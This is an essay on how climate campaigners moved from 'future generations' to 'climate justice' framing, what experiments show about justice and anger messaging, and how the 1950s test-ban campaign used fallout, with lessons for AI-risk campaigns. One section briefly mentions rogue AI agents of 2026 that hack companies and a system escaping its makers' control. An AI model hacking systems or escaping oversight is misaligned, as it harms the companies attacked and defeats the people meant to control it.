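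Leaders can change a movement's official frame years before its supporters adopt it. The sociologists Donatella della Porta and Louisa Parks traced the shift from "climate change" to "climate justice" in a 2014 book chapter. According to *Social movements and eco-social transition*, they argued that the justice frame let environmentalists return to local action and reconnect with other movements, but that activists took time to adopt it. Svensson and Wahlström report that by the 2015 Paris summit, journalists, governments and the Climate Action Network were all using the language of climate justice, which had become less hostile to the economic system.

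### What made the accusation believable?

Indian fishworkers and indigenous groups had their own organisations before the movement turned to climate justice, and many were already fighting drilling, mining or deforestation where they lived. Unlike unborn people, they could send someone to Bali to say what was happening to them.

Disasters showed other people harm in the present. A heatwave killed about 70,000 people in Europe in 2003. Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 in the Philippines in November 2013, days before that year's UN climate talks opened. Yusuf Baluch, a climate striker from Balochistan, told The Forge, a magazine for activists, that floods had destroyed his parents' entire village about 20 years earlier. But floods and typhoons have always killed people, so a government accused of causing one could reasonably answer that it was a natural event.

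Attribution science weakened that answer. Researchers use climate models to compare how likely an event is now with how likely it would have been without human emissions. If a heatwave of a given severity would have had a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year without emissions, and has a 1-in-25 chance with them, then emissions have quadrupled the risk and account for three-quarters of it. In 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen estimated that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a European summer as hot as that of 2003. Nobody could say which of the dead would otherwise have lived, but it was now much harder to call the deaths an act of God.

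It was still unclear whom to blame, because almost everybody burns fossil fuels. In 2015, journalists published documents showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned its managers about global warming since the late 1970s. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues later found that most of the company's projections had been accurate, while its public statements had exaggerated the uncertainty. Unlike motorists, who also contribute to climate change, Exxon had private forecasts of the damage and cast doubt on them in public.

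This evidence seems to have spread the justice frame rather than created it, since the Bali Principles came out two years before the study of the European heatwave and 13 years before the revelations about Exxon. Communities that were already losing land and homes felt wronged without needing a climate model, though people elsewhere may have needed one to agree with them. The effect of the evidence is hard to separate from the effects of the disasters and other changes in those years.

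### Loss and damage

The justice frame had its clearest effect on a part of the UN negotiations called loss and damage. The term covers actual harm from climate change, repairable or not, including lost lives, livelihoods and cultural heritage. In 1991, small island states asked for an international insurance pool to cover the costs of rising seas. Rich countries worried that any such scheme would be treated as an admission of guilt. Before the Paris summit, the United States and other developed countries had "unequivocally rejected" liability and compensation, according to the Center for American Progress (2015), a think tank.

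For years, the two sides in the climate negotiations discussed loss and damage in different terms. New Security Beat describes an analysis of newsletters circulated at the negotiations between 2003 and 2013, which found that discussions until 2009 tended to present loss and damage either as a matter of insurance and risk or as one of compensation and liability. Only the compensation framing implies that a flooded island has been wronged rather than unlucky. In 2013, governments agreed to create a body to deal with loss and damage, using language vague enough for each side to interpret in its own way.

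Allan and Hadden (2017), in *Exploring the framing power of NGOs in global climate politics*, argue that campaigners gained influence when they began to present loss and damage as a question of justice. The new frame attracted more news coverage, which made it more embarrassing for governments to leave the issue out of the Paris Agreement. It also helped campaigners form alliances with vulnerable countries and with one another. The agreement included a separate article on loss and damage, which many campaigners had wanted. Allan and Hadden don't claim that the campaigning was enough to secure it, and vulnerable countries had been pressing for help long before 2015.

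In return, developed countries were able to rule out liability and compensation explicitly. CSSN (2023), a network of social scientists who study climate politics, records this exclusion in its history of the talks. The recognition that campaigners won therefore left out the accusation that had made the harm an injustice.

The fund that governments agreed to set up in 2022 followed the same pattern. Floods that summer had killed more than 1,700 people in Pakistan, which was leading the main bloc of developing countries at the talks. The fund relies on voluntary contributions, and the first round of pledges totaled roughly $700 million. One widely used estimate puts developing countries' losses at between $290 billion and $580 billion a year by 2030, so even the lower figure is more than 400 times the pledges. The Bali coalition had demanded full compensation and wanted fossil-fuel companies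 to be strictly liable.

### Children with a claim of their own

The appeal to future generations returned in August 2018, when Greta Thunberg, aged 15, skipped school to protest outside the Swedish parliament. Her supporters formed Fridays for Future, a movement of school strikers. That December, Thunberg told the UN climate talks that she would celebrate her 75th birthday in 2078. "You say you love your children above all else," she said. "And yet you are stealing their future."

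Adults had been speaking for future victims since the 1980s, but the school strikers were future victims who could speak for themselves. Because they were already alive, they also avoided the philosophical puzzle of whether anyone can wrong people who are not yet born. They could be angry now about a stolen future, even though the loss was still to come.

Thunberg was speaking on behalf of Climate Justice Now, and in the same short speech she complained that the sufferings of the many "pay for the luxuries of the few". She evidently saw no need to choose between the two frames. Climate Action Network's *Fridays for the Rights of Future Generations*, a statement by young strikers, also combines them.

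As a remedy, though, the strikers mostly asked politicians to listen to researchers and act. The largest global strike, in September 2019, brought out about 7.6 million people in 185 countries. Svensson and Wahlström classified 2,053 strikers' answers about what should be done, from surveys in seven European cities that year. Almost half wanted governments to act through rules, taxes and other measures within the present system. Far fewer wanted ordinary people to change the system itself. The study's model predicted this answer from 22% of strikers on the far left and 7% of those in the political centre, and middle-aged strikers were more likely than teenagers to give it. None of the Facebook invitations explicitly called for system change, perhaps because the organisers wanted everybody to feel welcome.

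During the pandemic the strikers' message changed again. In 2021, activists from poorer countries took over the movement's global communication channels, according to RIFS Potsdam's *Is there a Future for the Climate Strike Movement?* (2022). They spoke for "most affected people and areas", or MAPA, which Fridays for Future defines in *What is MAPA and why should we pay attention to it?* as everyone in the Global South and marginalised groups anywhere. Disha Ravi, an Indian organiser quoted in The Forge, argued, "The climate crisis is about the Global South's present, not the Global North's future."

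Fridays for Future's *Global Climate Strike*, the call for a strike that September, accordingly blames a new culprit, the "elite of the Global North", and makes new demands: reparations, the cancellation of debts and the suspension of intellectual property rights on COVID-19 technologies. It accuses this elite of taking other people's land, whereas Thunberg had accused adults of stealing their own children's future. RIFS Potsdam notes that the strikes themselves still looked much like those of 2019 and still mainly aimed to raise awareness.

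### Who are the "future generations"?

Critics of the focus on future generations say that it hides people who are already suffering. Project Syndicate's *The Climate Movement's Racial Blind Spots* makes this case against the European climate movement, which middle-class white people dominate. When campaigners describe climate change as something that will happen to their children, they imply that it isn't happening to anyone yet. The article goes too far in claiming that this focus "completely ignores" present victims, since Thunberg mentioned both present victims and future generations in 2018. But speeches and banners have limited room, and the people with the best access to journalists tend to choose what goes on them.

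Choi (2023), in *Climate justice beyond intergenerational conflict*, interviewed school strikers in South Korea and found them ambivalent about the term "future generations" for other reasons. They first complained that older people were leaving them a damaged planet. But many older Koreans grew up poor, so it was hard to portray them as having enjoyed themselves and left their grandchildren to suffer the consequences. The strikers had also experienced age discrimination and exclusion from politics, and came to feel solidarity with other marginalised groups. Their focus shifted to countries' historical responsibility and then to social inequality in general. Choi held only eight interviews, so the findings may not apply to Korean strikers as a whole.

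The "future generations" label was still useful in court. Young activists sued the South Korean government in 2020, and on 29 August 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was incompatible with the constitution, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate Youth Council 2024 (Part 1)* reports. Firstpost's *30,000 South Koreans have taken to the streets in Seoul* (2024) says the court faulted the law for failing to protect basic rights and future generations. Nine days after the ruling, the marchers in Firstpost's headline called for climate justice.

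People elsewhere also kept using the older frame. Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, is named after a danger to everyone. *(Re)configuring moral boundaries of intergenerational justice*, a study of 20 activist parents in Britain, found that they campaigned over harm to the next generation. It also found that they tended to treat adults without children as having less right to speak, which suggests that a group identity built around the future can still exclude people.

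### Climate victims in court

A court has to decide who the victims are before it can help them, and judges have given different answers.

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young Americans argued in 2015 that their government was violating their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. An appeals court agreed in 2020 that some of them had suffered real injuries, but held that judges had no power to order the sweeping remedy they wanted. The case ended in 2025. Sixteen young people did better in *Held v. Montana* because they had a narrower target, a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects. A judge struck down that law in 2023 under the state constitution's guarantee of a clean and healthful environment, and Montana's supreme court upheld her decision the following year.

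In the leading European case, KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that heatwaves were especially dangerous to them. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. But only the association won, because the court decided that the four women who had also sued as individuals were not affected severely enough to count as victims. On the same day, the court rejected a case by six young people from Portugal, largely because they had sued dozens of foreign governments and had not first gone to court at home.

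The International Court of Justice went further in July 2025, in an advisory opinion that Pacific law students had begun campaigning for in 2019. The court said that countries have a legal duty to protect the climate, and that a country that breaks it may have to pay reparations if a claimant can show a sufficiently direct link to the harm. The opinion isn't binding, but it returned to the question of liability, which rich countries had tried to keep out of the Paris Agreement.

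### Would fixing today's harm prevent tomorrow's?

Some of what helped climate campaigners has an AI counterpart. Unions, bereaved parents and neighbours of data centres are organised and can speak for themselves. Company leaders' public warnings are evidence of what AI companies knew, as the Exxon documents were for the oil industry. Campaigners can also point to some incidents involving the rogue agents of 2026, though none was a disaster.

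AI catastrophe has no equivalent of climate attribution science. Climate researchers have long weather records and models based on physics, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate how much one company's new model adds to the risk.

The bigger difference is that climate change harms present and future victims through the same cause. When a power station burns coal, the carbon dioxide adds to the warming behind today's heatwaves. Much of it will stay in the air for centuries, so it will also add to the warming of 2100. If people in a flooded village persuade a government to close the power station, they also protect people who don't exist yet, whether or not they were thinking of them.

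Even climate campaigners have had to be careful when linking local harms to climate change. The Bali coalition called climate change "a global manifestation" of harms that local communities suffer from drilling, refining and burning fuel. The same fuels do cause both problems, but not every remedy for the local harms also limits climate change. A filter on a chimney, for example, can remove the soot that makes neighbours ill while letting the carbon dioxide through.

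The same test works for AI. Suppose somebody fixed a present harm to the satisfaction of its victims. Would a catastrophe become less likely?

| Present harm | A remedy its victims might accept | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that encourage suicide | Age checks and safer responses | Little, because companies could keep building more capable systems |
| Training on artists' work without permission | Consent and payment | Little, beyond making training more expensive |
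| Noise and water use at a data centre | Better cooling or a different site | None if the company builds it elsewhere, and some if opposition limits computing power overall |
| Job losses | Income support or limits on automation | None from income support, and some from limits that discourage more capable systems |
| AI agents that hack companies | Monitoring, and testing by outsiders before release | Probably the most, because the failure of control is similar |

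These are judgments rather than measurements, and they depend on which catastrophe someone has in mind. Better safeguards against using chatbots for fraud might also help prevent people from using them to make a virus, but they wouldn't stop a system that escaped its makers' control.

Campaigners can reply that these harms share an earlier cause. They can point out that the same companies race to release products outsiders haven't checked, and that nobody makes them pay for the damage. There is much truth in this, and a regulator with strong powers could reduce several of the harms at once. But a shared culprit links the harms less closely than a shared cause would, so fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a factory owner's greed may explain both underpaid workers and carelessly stored explosives, but raising wages will not make the explosives safer.

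Hacking by AI agents comes closest to the climate case, because a company that learns to control today's agents has learned something it will need for more powerful ones. But the known victims of this hacking are mostly companies and software developers, who don't live near one another or share a union.

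## Did justice framing win the climate movement more support?

Justice framing probably did little to raise overall public support for climate policy, and some versions reduced support among American conservatives. But the anger that an injustice frame is meant to provoke seems to make people more willing to act. Governments have also made concessions to the justice movement, though many were limited or easy to reverse. These findings are consistent because public support, activism and policy adoption are separate outcomes, and a frame can help one while hurting another.

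### Race, class and the Green New Deal

In 2021 the political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla released the results of an experiment that started a debate in the American press. They showed 5,089 people descriptions of Democratic policies. According to Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism*, these included a $15 minimum wage, Medicare for All and the Green New Deal, a plan to cut emissions while creating jobs and reducing inequality. Some participants read a neutral description, while others read an argument based on class, racial equality, or both.

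English and Kalla found that the class argument raised support by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and raised the share of people in favour by 2.1 percentage points. In a passage quoted in Jabberwocking's *Should Democrats Emphasize Racial Justice?*, they reported that neither the racial argument nor the combined one had a detectable effect overall.

Teixeira (2021), in *The Negative Payoff to Racial Framing of Policy Issues*, took the experiment as clear evidence that racial framing reduces support, even compared with a neutral description. Semrau (2021), in *A new study involving 5,089 participants finds that anti-racism does not hurt*, replied that support fell only among Republicans, and only when they read the combined argument. The same argument made Democrats more supportive, and independents didn't respond significantly to any of the arguments. Semrau is right about the overall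 result, although the class argument did do slightly better, as Teixeira said.

Slow Boring concludes more narrowly that politicians should talk about racism where discrimination is the problem but shouldn't attach it to policies that aren't about race. A low-paid worker may welcome a higher minimum wage and be puzzled to hear that it fights racism. Black participants also found the class argument more persuasive than the racial one. Which argument works best may depend on the subject. In an experiment on alternatives to imprisonment with 2,320 voters in Los Angeles County, messages about both race and class worked best.

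Only one of the policies that Slow Boring lists was mainly about the climate. The arguments were also about who would benefit from a policy, whereas the climate justice movement accuses someone of causing the harm. A participant could read about racial gaps without being told that an oil company had hidden what it knew, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the kind of accusation that Gamson thought would make people angry.

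### Adding other policies to climate policy

Many climate justice campaigners want to change climate policy as well as how it is described, by adding housing, jobs or help for disadvantaged groups to climate laws. Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested this approach in 2020 with 2,476 Americans and 40 climate, social and economic policies. They used conjoint experiments, in which researchers assemble policy packages at random, ask people to judge them, and work out how much each component adds to support.

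Climate packages became more popular, especially among people of colour, when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee, according to the abstract Auburn University posted for a talk by Bergquist. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* reports that adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points, compared with packages that had no economic policy.

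Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, got a less encouraging result. They asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, including a carbon tax and research funding. One group saw each policy alone, and the others saw it paired with something else. The table shows support on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The last two columns leave out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

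| What people saw | Change in overall support | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy alone | – | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| With social justice | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| With roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| With a pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

A fall of 0.05 is equivalent to 15 in every 100 people moving one step down the scale, for example from slightly supporting a policy to slightly opposing it. Social justice measures put conservatives off without winning over liberals, most of whom already supported the policies. The concession to conservatives also failed, losing liberals and gaining hardly anyone. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like.

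Critics of climate justice can fairly cite this experiment, but it has limits. The justice measures included a commission to monitor how policies affect women and racial minorities, and a rule awarding at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts to businesses owned by women or minorities. People can dislike such a rule and still agree that oil companies have wronged flood victims. The experiment therefore shows that adding a demand is risky, but it doesn't show whether calling something unjust is.

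The justice measures also didn't create the political divide, since liberals and conservatives were already 0.27 apart on climate policy alone. The gap was 0.35 when social justice was added, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

Economic measures raised support in one study and made no difference in the other. Marshall and colleagues note that the gain in the earlier study came from Democrats, while Republicans' support didn't change. The studies used different methods and tested different measures, so each result could be right for the packages tested. On this evidence, help with jobs or housing looks fairly safe to add and sometimes useful, while measures aimed at particular social groups are riskier.

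Recent research on class supports the same conclusion. *The Left's Coalition Crisis* (2026), a report by Joan Williams and Jared Abbott, finds that ten of the top twelve priorities of working-class Americans are economic. Jacobin's *The Class Divide Haunting Climate Politics* (2026) reports that climate messages popular with liberal graduates often don't appeal to working-class people, who do like climate policies that address their everyday material concerns.

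### Justice without blame

A European study used language closer to the movement's own. In 2021 the charity Climate Outreach and its partners surveyed more than 6,000 people aged 18 to 35 in six countries, then held 20 workshops with people who were worried about the climate but mostly not active. *Communicating climate justice with young adults in Europe* (Gellatly, Webster and colleagues) reports that most of those surveyed couldn't define "climate justice" but often agreed with the ideas behind it. Nearly three-quarters thought the most affected communities should have more say in decisions, and four in ten thought that solving climate change required redistributing resources from the wealthy.

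People in the workshops readily criticised big corporations and the governments of rich countries, but many disliked messages that did the same, because they thought blame would divide people who needed to cooperate. They preferred "balance" and "redistribution" to "taking away" power from anyone, and had mixed feelings about compensation. Nobody in the 20 workshops mentioned colonialism without prompting, though the founders of the climate justice movement saw the past conduct of rich countries as central to the problem.

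This is awkward for Gamson's argument, because the participants accepted that somebody was responsible and still didn't want a campaign to say so. However, they were discussing wording politely with strangers in a workshop, and people who dislike an accusation there might shout it at a march. The participants were also mostly on the left or in the centre. Resistance might be greater among right-of-centre people in Britain, since Lorraine Whitmarsh and Adam Corner found in 2017 that a climate justice narrative polarised British participants along political lines.

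### Does anger about injustice make people act?

Surveys had long shown that people who are angry about climate change do more about it, but activism might cause the anger. To test whether anger leads to action, *Engaging through enraging* made some participants angrier by asking them to explain why inaction on climate change angered them. These participants were more willing than a control group to join collective action and make personal sacrifices, and more supportive of taxing polluters and compensating people who suffer losses.

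In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make people angry specifically about the injustice of climate change. This also worked better than the control task, but no better than general anger about climate change. That may not be strong evidence against the injustice frame, because people explaining why inaction angers them may well mention greedy companies or broken promises, in which case both groups were angry about an injustice. Surprisingly, anger about injustice produced similar responses across the political spectrum, unlike the justice measures that Marshall and colleagues tested.

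Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of communicating climate change threat*, provoked anger less directly. They showed 570 people in Britain one of two almost six-minute videos. One was a Greenpeace film about two Welsh villages that the authorities plan to abandon to the rising sea, in which residents describe what is happening to their homes. The other showed a physics experiment about greenhouse gases. Viewers of the Greenpeace film rated their anger at 72 out of 100 on average, compared with 64 for viewers of the physics video.

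The film had no direct effect on people's willingness to take action, which ranged from buying second-hand goods to campaigning. It seemed to work only through anger, while worry predicted nothing, much as in the British trial of messages about AI. (As in that trial, the researchers didn't randomly assign the anger itself.)

The film also made people with an authoritarian predisposition angrier, meaning those who value conformity and tradition over personal independence, but they were less angry about climate change in general and less willing to act on it. It also made their attitudes slightly more authoritarian on questions such as obedience to leaders and harsher punishment. Spaiser and colleagues think such people suppress anger at their own leaders and redirect it at outsiders, but acknowledge that they may simply be more sceptical about climate change. The sample was also 69% female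 and unusually well educated, so this finding needs repeating before campaigners rely on it.

Anger seems to work best alongside some reason for hope. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans in *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*. The most consistently effective one emphasised that people can achieve something together and that taking part feels good. It raised climate advocacy by up to 10 percentage points and was also the most effective among Democrats.

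*Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action*, which uses data from the same people, reports that the interventions with the largest gains aroused both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. In a further experiment with 1,986 people, researchers tested emotional content and evidence that action works, both separately and together. The combination did best, as Gamson would have expected.

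### Near enough to matter, early enough to stop

Climate campaigners shifted their emphasis from future victims to present ones, but present victims can seem remote too. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) notes that about 40% of Americans report little or no effect of climate change in their own communities. To them, a flood in Pakistan today may feel as distant as a flood in 2080.

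Ioana Sendroiu, Amalia Álvarez-Benjumea and Fabian Winter surveyed 875 people in Germany in May 2022. Those who had experienced the effects of climate change were more likely to act, according to the American Sociological Association's *Perceptions of the Past and the Future Affect Individual Climate Change Action* (2025). The survey also asked when climate change would become, or had become, irreversible. People who chose the near future or the recent past took the most action, according to The Society Pages' *It Takes More than Just Concern to Participate in Climate Action* (2026). Those who chose the distant future or the distant past did less, presumably because they saw no hurry or no hope.

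People who were worried about climate change did more about it, but people who thought others were very worried did less. Winter suggests in *New Article* (University of Zurich) that expecting others to deal with the problem gives people an excuse not to act. If so, a campaign could lead its own supporters to do less by telling them how many people already agree.

An earlier set of American experiments seems to point the other way. *Anger consensus messaging can enhance expectations for collective action* (Sabherwal, 2021) reports a pilot and two experiments with 1,529 people in total. Those who read that more and more Americans were angry about their country's inaction on climate change expected more collective action in future and thought that more Americans supported climate policy. The effects were similar across parties. When the message was tailored to both parties, it also raised people's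 own support.

Both findings can be true, because expecting a big protest differs from going to one. People may also need to believe that enough others care to make a protest worthwhile, but not so many that their own attendance makes no difference. The German survey can't establish cause, though, and people who do a lot for the climate may simply rate other people's efforts lower.

### Future generations or justice?

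No published experiment appears to have compared how many people act after receiving a message about present injustice with how many act after receiving one about future generations. *Public communication of climate and justice* (Tschötschel, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 250 studies and found that about half concerned activism and protest, while only a small cluster dealt with how messages affect people's attitudes or behaviour. Most of the research was qualitative and covered a single country.

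The future-generations appeal has some experimental support of its own. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions in 63 countries. Asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the 11 interventions was a justice message. None increased the most effortful behaviour the researchers measured, which was working through a task to get trees planted, and several reduced it.

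Existing experiments therefore don't show whether the climate movement gained or lost public support by changing its frame. The older appeal had a small effect on opinion and none on effort, and researchers haven't tested whether the justice frame does better.

### Did the justice frame narrow the coalition?

The Green New Deal is the best American evidence for the charge that justice framing polarised opinion on climate policy. When researchers first asked about the plan in December 2018, 81% of registered voters supported it, including 57% of conservative Republicans. Opinion polarised within four months as people heard more about it, according to a study that McConnell cites. The name itself may have come to signal a person's party. When the Senate voted on a resolution for the plan in March 2019, no senator voted in favour.

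Defenders can reply that the plan didn't change between the two surveys. Voters had learned who supported and opposed it, and a plain carbon tax might have lost support in the same way. Diamond and Zhao (2021), in *Whose policy is it anyway?*, likewise found that support for clean-energy policy depends on the messenger as well as the message, and that some messengers and some messages work across party lines.

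The combined approach later produced the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, which paired clean-energy subsidies with cheaper prescription drugs and included grants for polluted neighbourhoods. No Republican voted for it. President Biden had also promised disadvantaged communities 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments, under a policy called Justice40. President Trump revoked that policy on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in July Congress cut back much of the subsidy programme. A broader coalition might have protected these policies better, but the ordinary tax credits were vulnerable too, so the justice label can't fully explain the reversals.

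At the UN, the justice frame helped win concessions on loss and damage, though not compensation. An alliance with dozens of vulnerable countries, whose governments had votes in the negotiations, mattered more there than broad support in the US. The frame could still have been the right one for delegates from countries such as the Marshall Islands, even if it put off American voters.

Ignoring justice can also reduce support. In 2018 France planned to raise fuel taxes, partly to reduce emissions. Drivers who felt they were paying for a problem caused by richer people started the Yellow Vest protests, and the government dropped the increase. Tschötschel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a sense of injustice was part of the motive. The protesters framed the climate policy itself as the injustice. Opponents of climate action have adopted the same language, for instance by claiming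 that the Paris Agreement will increase inequality.

One can also object to judging the frame by its popularity at all. Many of its supporters adopted it because they thought it was true, and would have kept it even if it had lowered support by a few points in a survey.

### A six-minute video and thirty years of organising

Judging by these experiments, making people angry can help campaigns against other future dangers if people also hear what they can do. A deadline seems to motivate people most when it is close but still leaves time to act. Attaching a separate, divisive policy to the main demand is riskier than explaining who is behaving badly.

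Democrats and Republicans both liked the Green New Deal at first, but opinion quickly split along party lines. This is a particular warning for AI campaigners. Democrats and Republicans have been about equally worried about AI in some polls, but that agreement may last only until voters associate the cause with one party.

These experiments don't show how a frame will perform over decades. Participants usually see one message, answer questions immediately and never hear from an opponent. In real politics, people hear a message hundreds of times, often from someone attacking it. An effect of two percentage points could fade within days, or it could grow as friends and newspapers repeat the argument.

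Average scores, including those from message tests about AI, can also hide the few recruits who matter most to a movement. Suppose a justice message reaches 10,000 people, turns 500 mild supporters into mild opponents and persuades 50 others to give up an evening every week. A survey would show support falling by five percentage points, but a local organiser would welcome the 50 volunteers. The message would hurt a campaign facing a referendum, where mild supporters' votes count as much as anyone's, but help one that needs to keep a picket going through the winter.

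Experiments also miss the organisations that a frame brings in, such as the Indian fishworkers' forum that endorsed the Bali Principles.

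## What happened when the nuclear test-ban campaign led with fallout?

In the late 1950s, nuclear tests were scattering radioactive fallout, and some of it was getting into milk. Campaigners who feared nuclear war made this existing harm their main complaint, and in 1963 they helped win a treaty that ended most tests in the open air. The governments that signed it then tested underground and kept building weapons, while much of the public stopped worrying about nuclear war.

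Fallout was only partly a borrowed grievance, a complaint about one harm that a campaign takes up although its main concern is another. It was only partly borrowed because many campaigners sincerely feared both fallout and war, and the same bombs created both dangers.

### Poison in the milk

A nuclear bomb that explodes in the open air throws radioactive particles high into the atmosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring them down. One of them, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium. Plants absorb it from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. About half the strontium-90 in people's diets came from milk, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet*.

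*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how fallout became a danger to Americans at home. In 1954, American tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, bringing illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 strontium-90 had appeared in American wheat and milk. The chemist Linus Pauling had predicted in 1957 that the tests already carried out would kill a million people early and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects.

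Nobody could check Pauling's estimate by finding the victims, because a leukaemia caused by fallout looks like any other. But parents knew that their children were drinking milk contaminated by fallout, which governments were testing the bombs, and that none of them had asked for parents' consent.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) announced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement about "a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". A later advertisement showed the childcare expert Benjamin Spock frowning at a young girl, above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the temporary halt to testing to continue. Boyer credits the campaign with strengthening opposition to tests, although that opposition also fell whenever relations with the Soviet Union got worse.

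### 300,000 baby teeth

In December 1958, scientists and other St. Louis residents began collecting baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* describes volunteers handing out forms through schools, libraries, churches and dentists, and giving buttons to children who sent in a tooth. They had collected more than 300,000 teeth by 1970. Medical Xpress (2009) reports that children born in 1964 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

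Accounts differ on how much the survey influenced the treaty. St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008) credits rising radioactivity in the teeth and a rise in childhood cancers with convincing President Kennedy to sign it. But the fiftyfold increase can't have convinced him, because it was found in children born in 1964, after he signed. Results published in 1961 had shown a smaller rise. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) claim only that the survey "played a role" in the treaty's ratification, which is easier to believe.

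Collecting baby teeth may also have helped the campaign by giving ordinary families something to do, since children could contribute their teeth as evidence.

### The mother tongue

Women Strike for Peace began in 1961, and about 50,000 women in 60 cities joined its first protests. In January 1962, nearly 2,000 women and children picketed the White House in pouring rain. One sign read "When it rains, it pours- Strontium 90". Boulton writes in a University of Sheffield history magazine that the group dominated press coverage of the anti-nuclear movement, mainly by presenting its members as middle-class mothers.

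Most members of Women Strike for Peace were housewives with children at home, but some had been union or peace activists since the 1930s. The Los Angeles Times' *Next Time, Listen to Mother* cites the historian Amy Swerdlow's observation that they chose to speak in a simple "mother tongue". Their placards demanded "Pure Milk, Not Poison", while their motto, according to American University Library's *Women Strike for Peace*, was "End the Arms Race – Not the Human Race". They lobbied Congress constantly and sent 50 women to the disarmament talks in Geneva.

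Motherhood probably also gave the women in the campaign some political protection. In 1960 a senator accused SANE of harbouring communists. SANE then barred communists from membership, which led Pauling and other directors to resign. Mothers asking for clean milk were harder to portray as Soviet agents, though a congressional committee did question members of Women Strike for Peace in December 1962.

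### Why did the treaty leave out underground tests?

Officials' private remarks suggest that public opinion mattered. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, the historian Wittner quotes President Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the country was "up against an extremely difficult world opinion situation". His secretary of state warned him that the "political losses" from more testing would outweigh "the slight military gains". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958, but testing resumed in September 1961.

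The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to war and gave new impetus to the test-ban talks, as Wittner explains in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*. Fear of war may therefore have done as much as fear of fallout to bring about the 1963 agreement. Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and drafted part of the speech that won Khrushchev over.

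Fallout helps explain what the agreement covered. A complete ban required a way to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept only three, according to a history published by Macmillan. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water avoided this dispute and also addressed the fallout that was contaminating milk.

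Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016* lists every known nuclear explosion by year, including the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its figures add up as follows.

| | 1945–1963 | 1964–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere or under water | 461 | 69 |
| Underground | 141 | 1,386 |
| Total | 602 | 1,455 |

France and China, which didn't sign the treaty, carried out all 69 of the later above-ground tests. Some underground tests leaked, but a fully contained one releases very little fallout, so the treaty largely solved the problem parents had complained about.

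The 1963 test-ban treaty did not slow testing. The United States carried out 229 tests in the five years after 1963, compared with 153 in the five years before. The earlier temporary halt in testing doesn't explain the difference, because the United States carried out only 151 tests between 1954 and 1958. The treaty also did not limit the number of weapons. By later estimates, the world had a little over 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. Wittner put the number at roughly 12,500 in 2023.

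### Did the treaty end the pressure too soon?

The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Boyer quotes the arms-control specialist Bernard Feld, who concluded in 1975 that the test-ban treaty had been an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

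Boyer attributes the decline to the treaty, but also to enthusiasm for nuclear power, strategists' reassuring theories of deterrence and the Vietnam War. In 1969, 63% of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and 2% listed the danger of nuclear war. SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name that year.

But the Student Peace Union collapsed before the major escalation in Vietnam in February 1965, so the war can't explain everything. The treaty made the danger seem smaller, and underground tests were much easier to ignore. The danger of war may really have fallen too, as relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban crisis. In that case people had good reason to worry less, even though the weapons were still there.

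Wittner agrees that pressure fell once fallout was no longer a major concern, but still calls the treaty a turning point. It showed that the two sides could reach an agreement, and many more followed, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. People had expected nuclear weapons to spread widely, yet only nine countries have them today.

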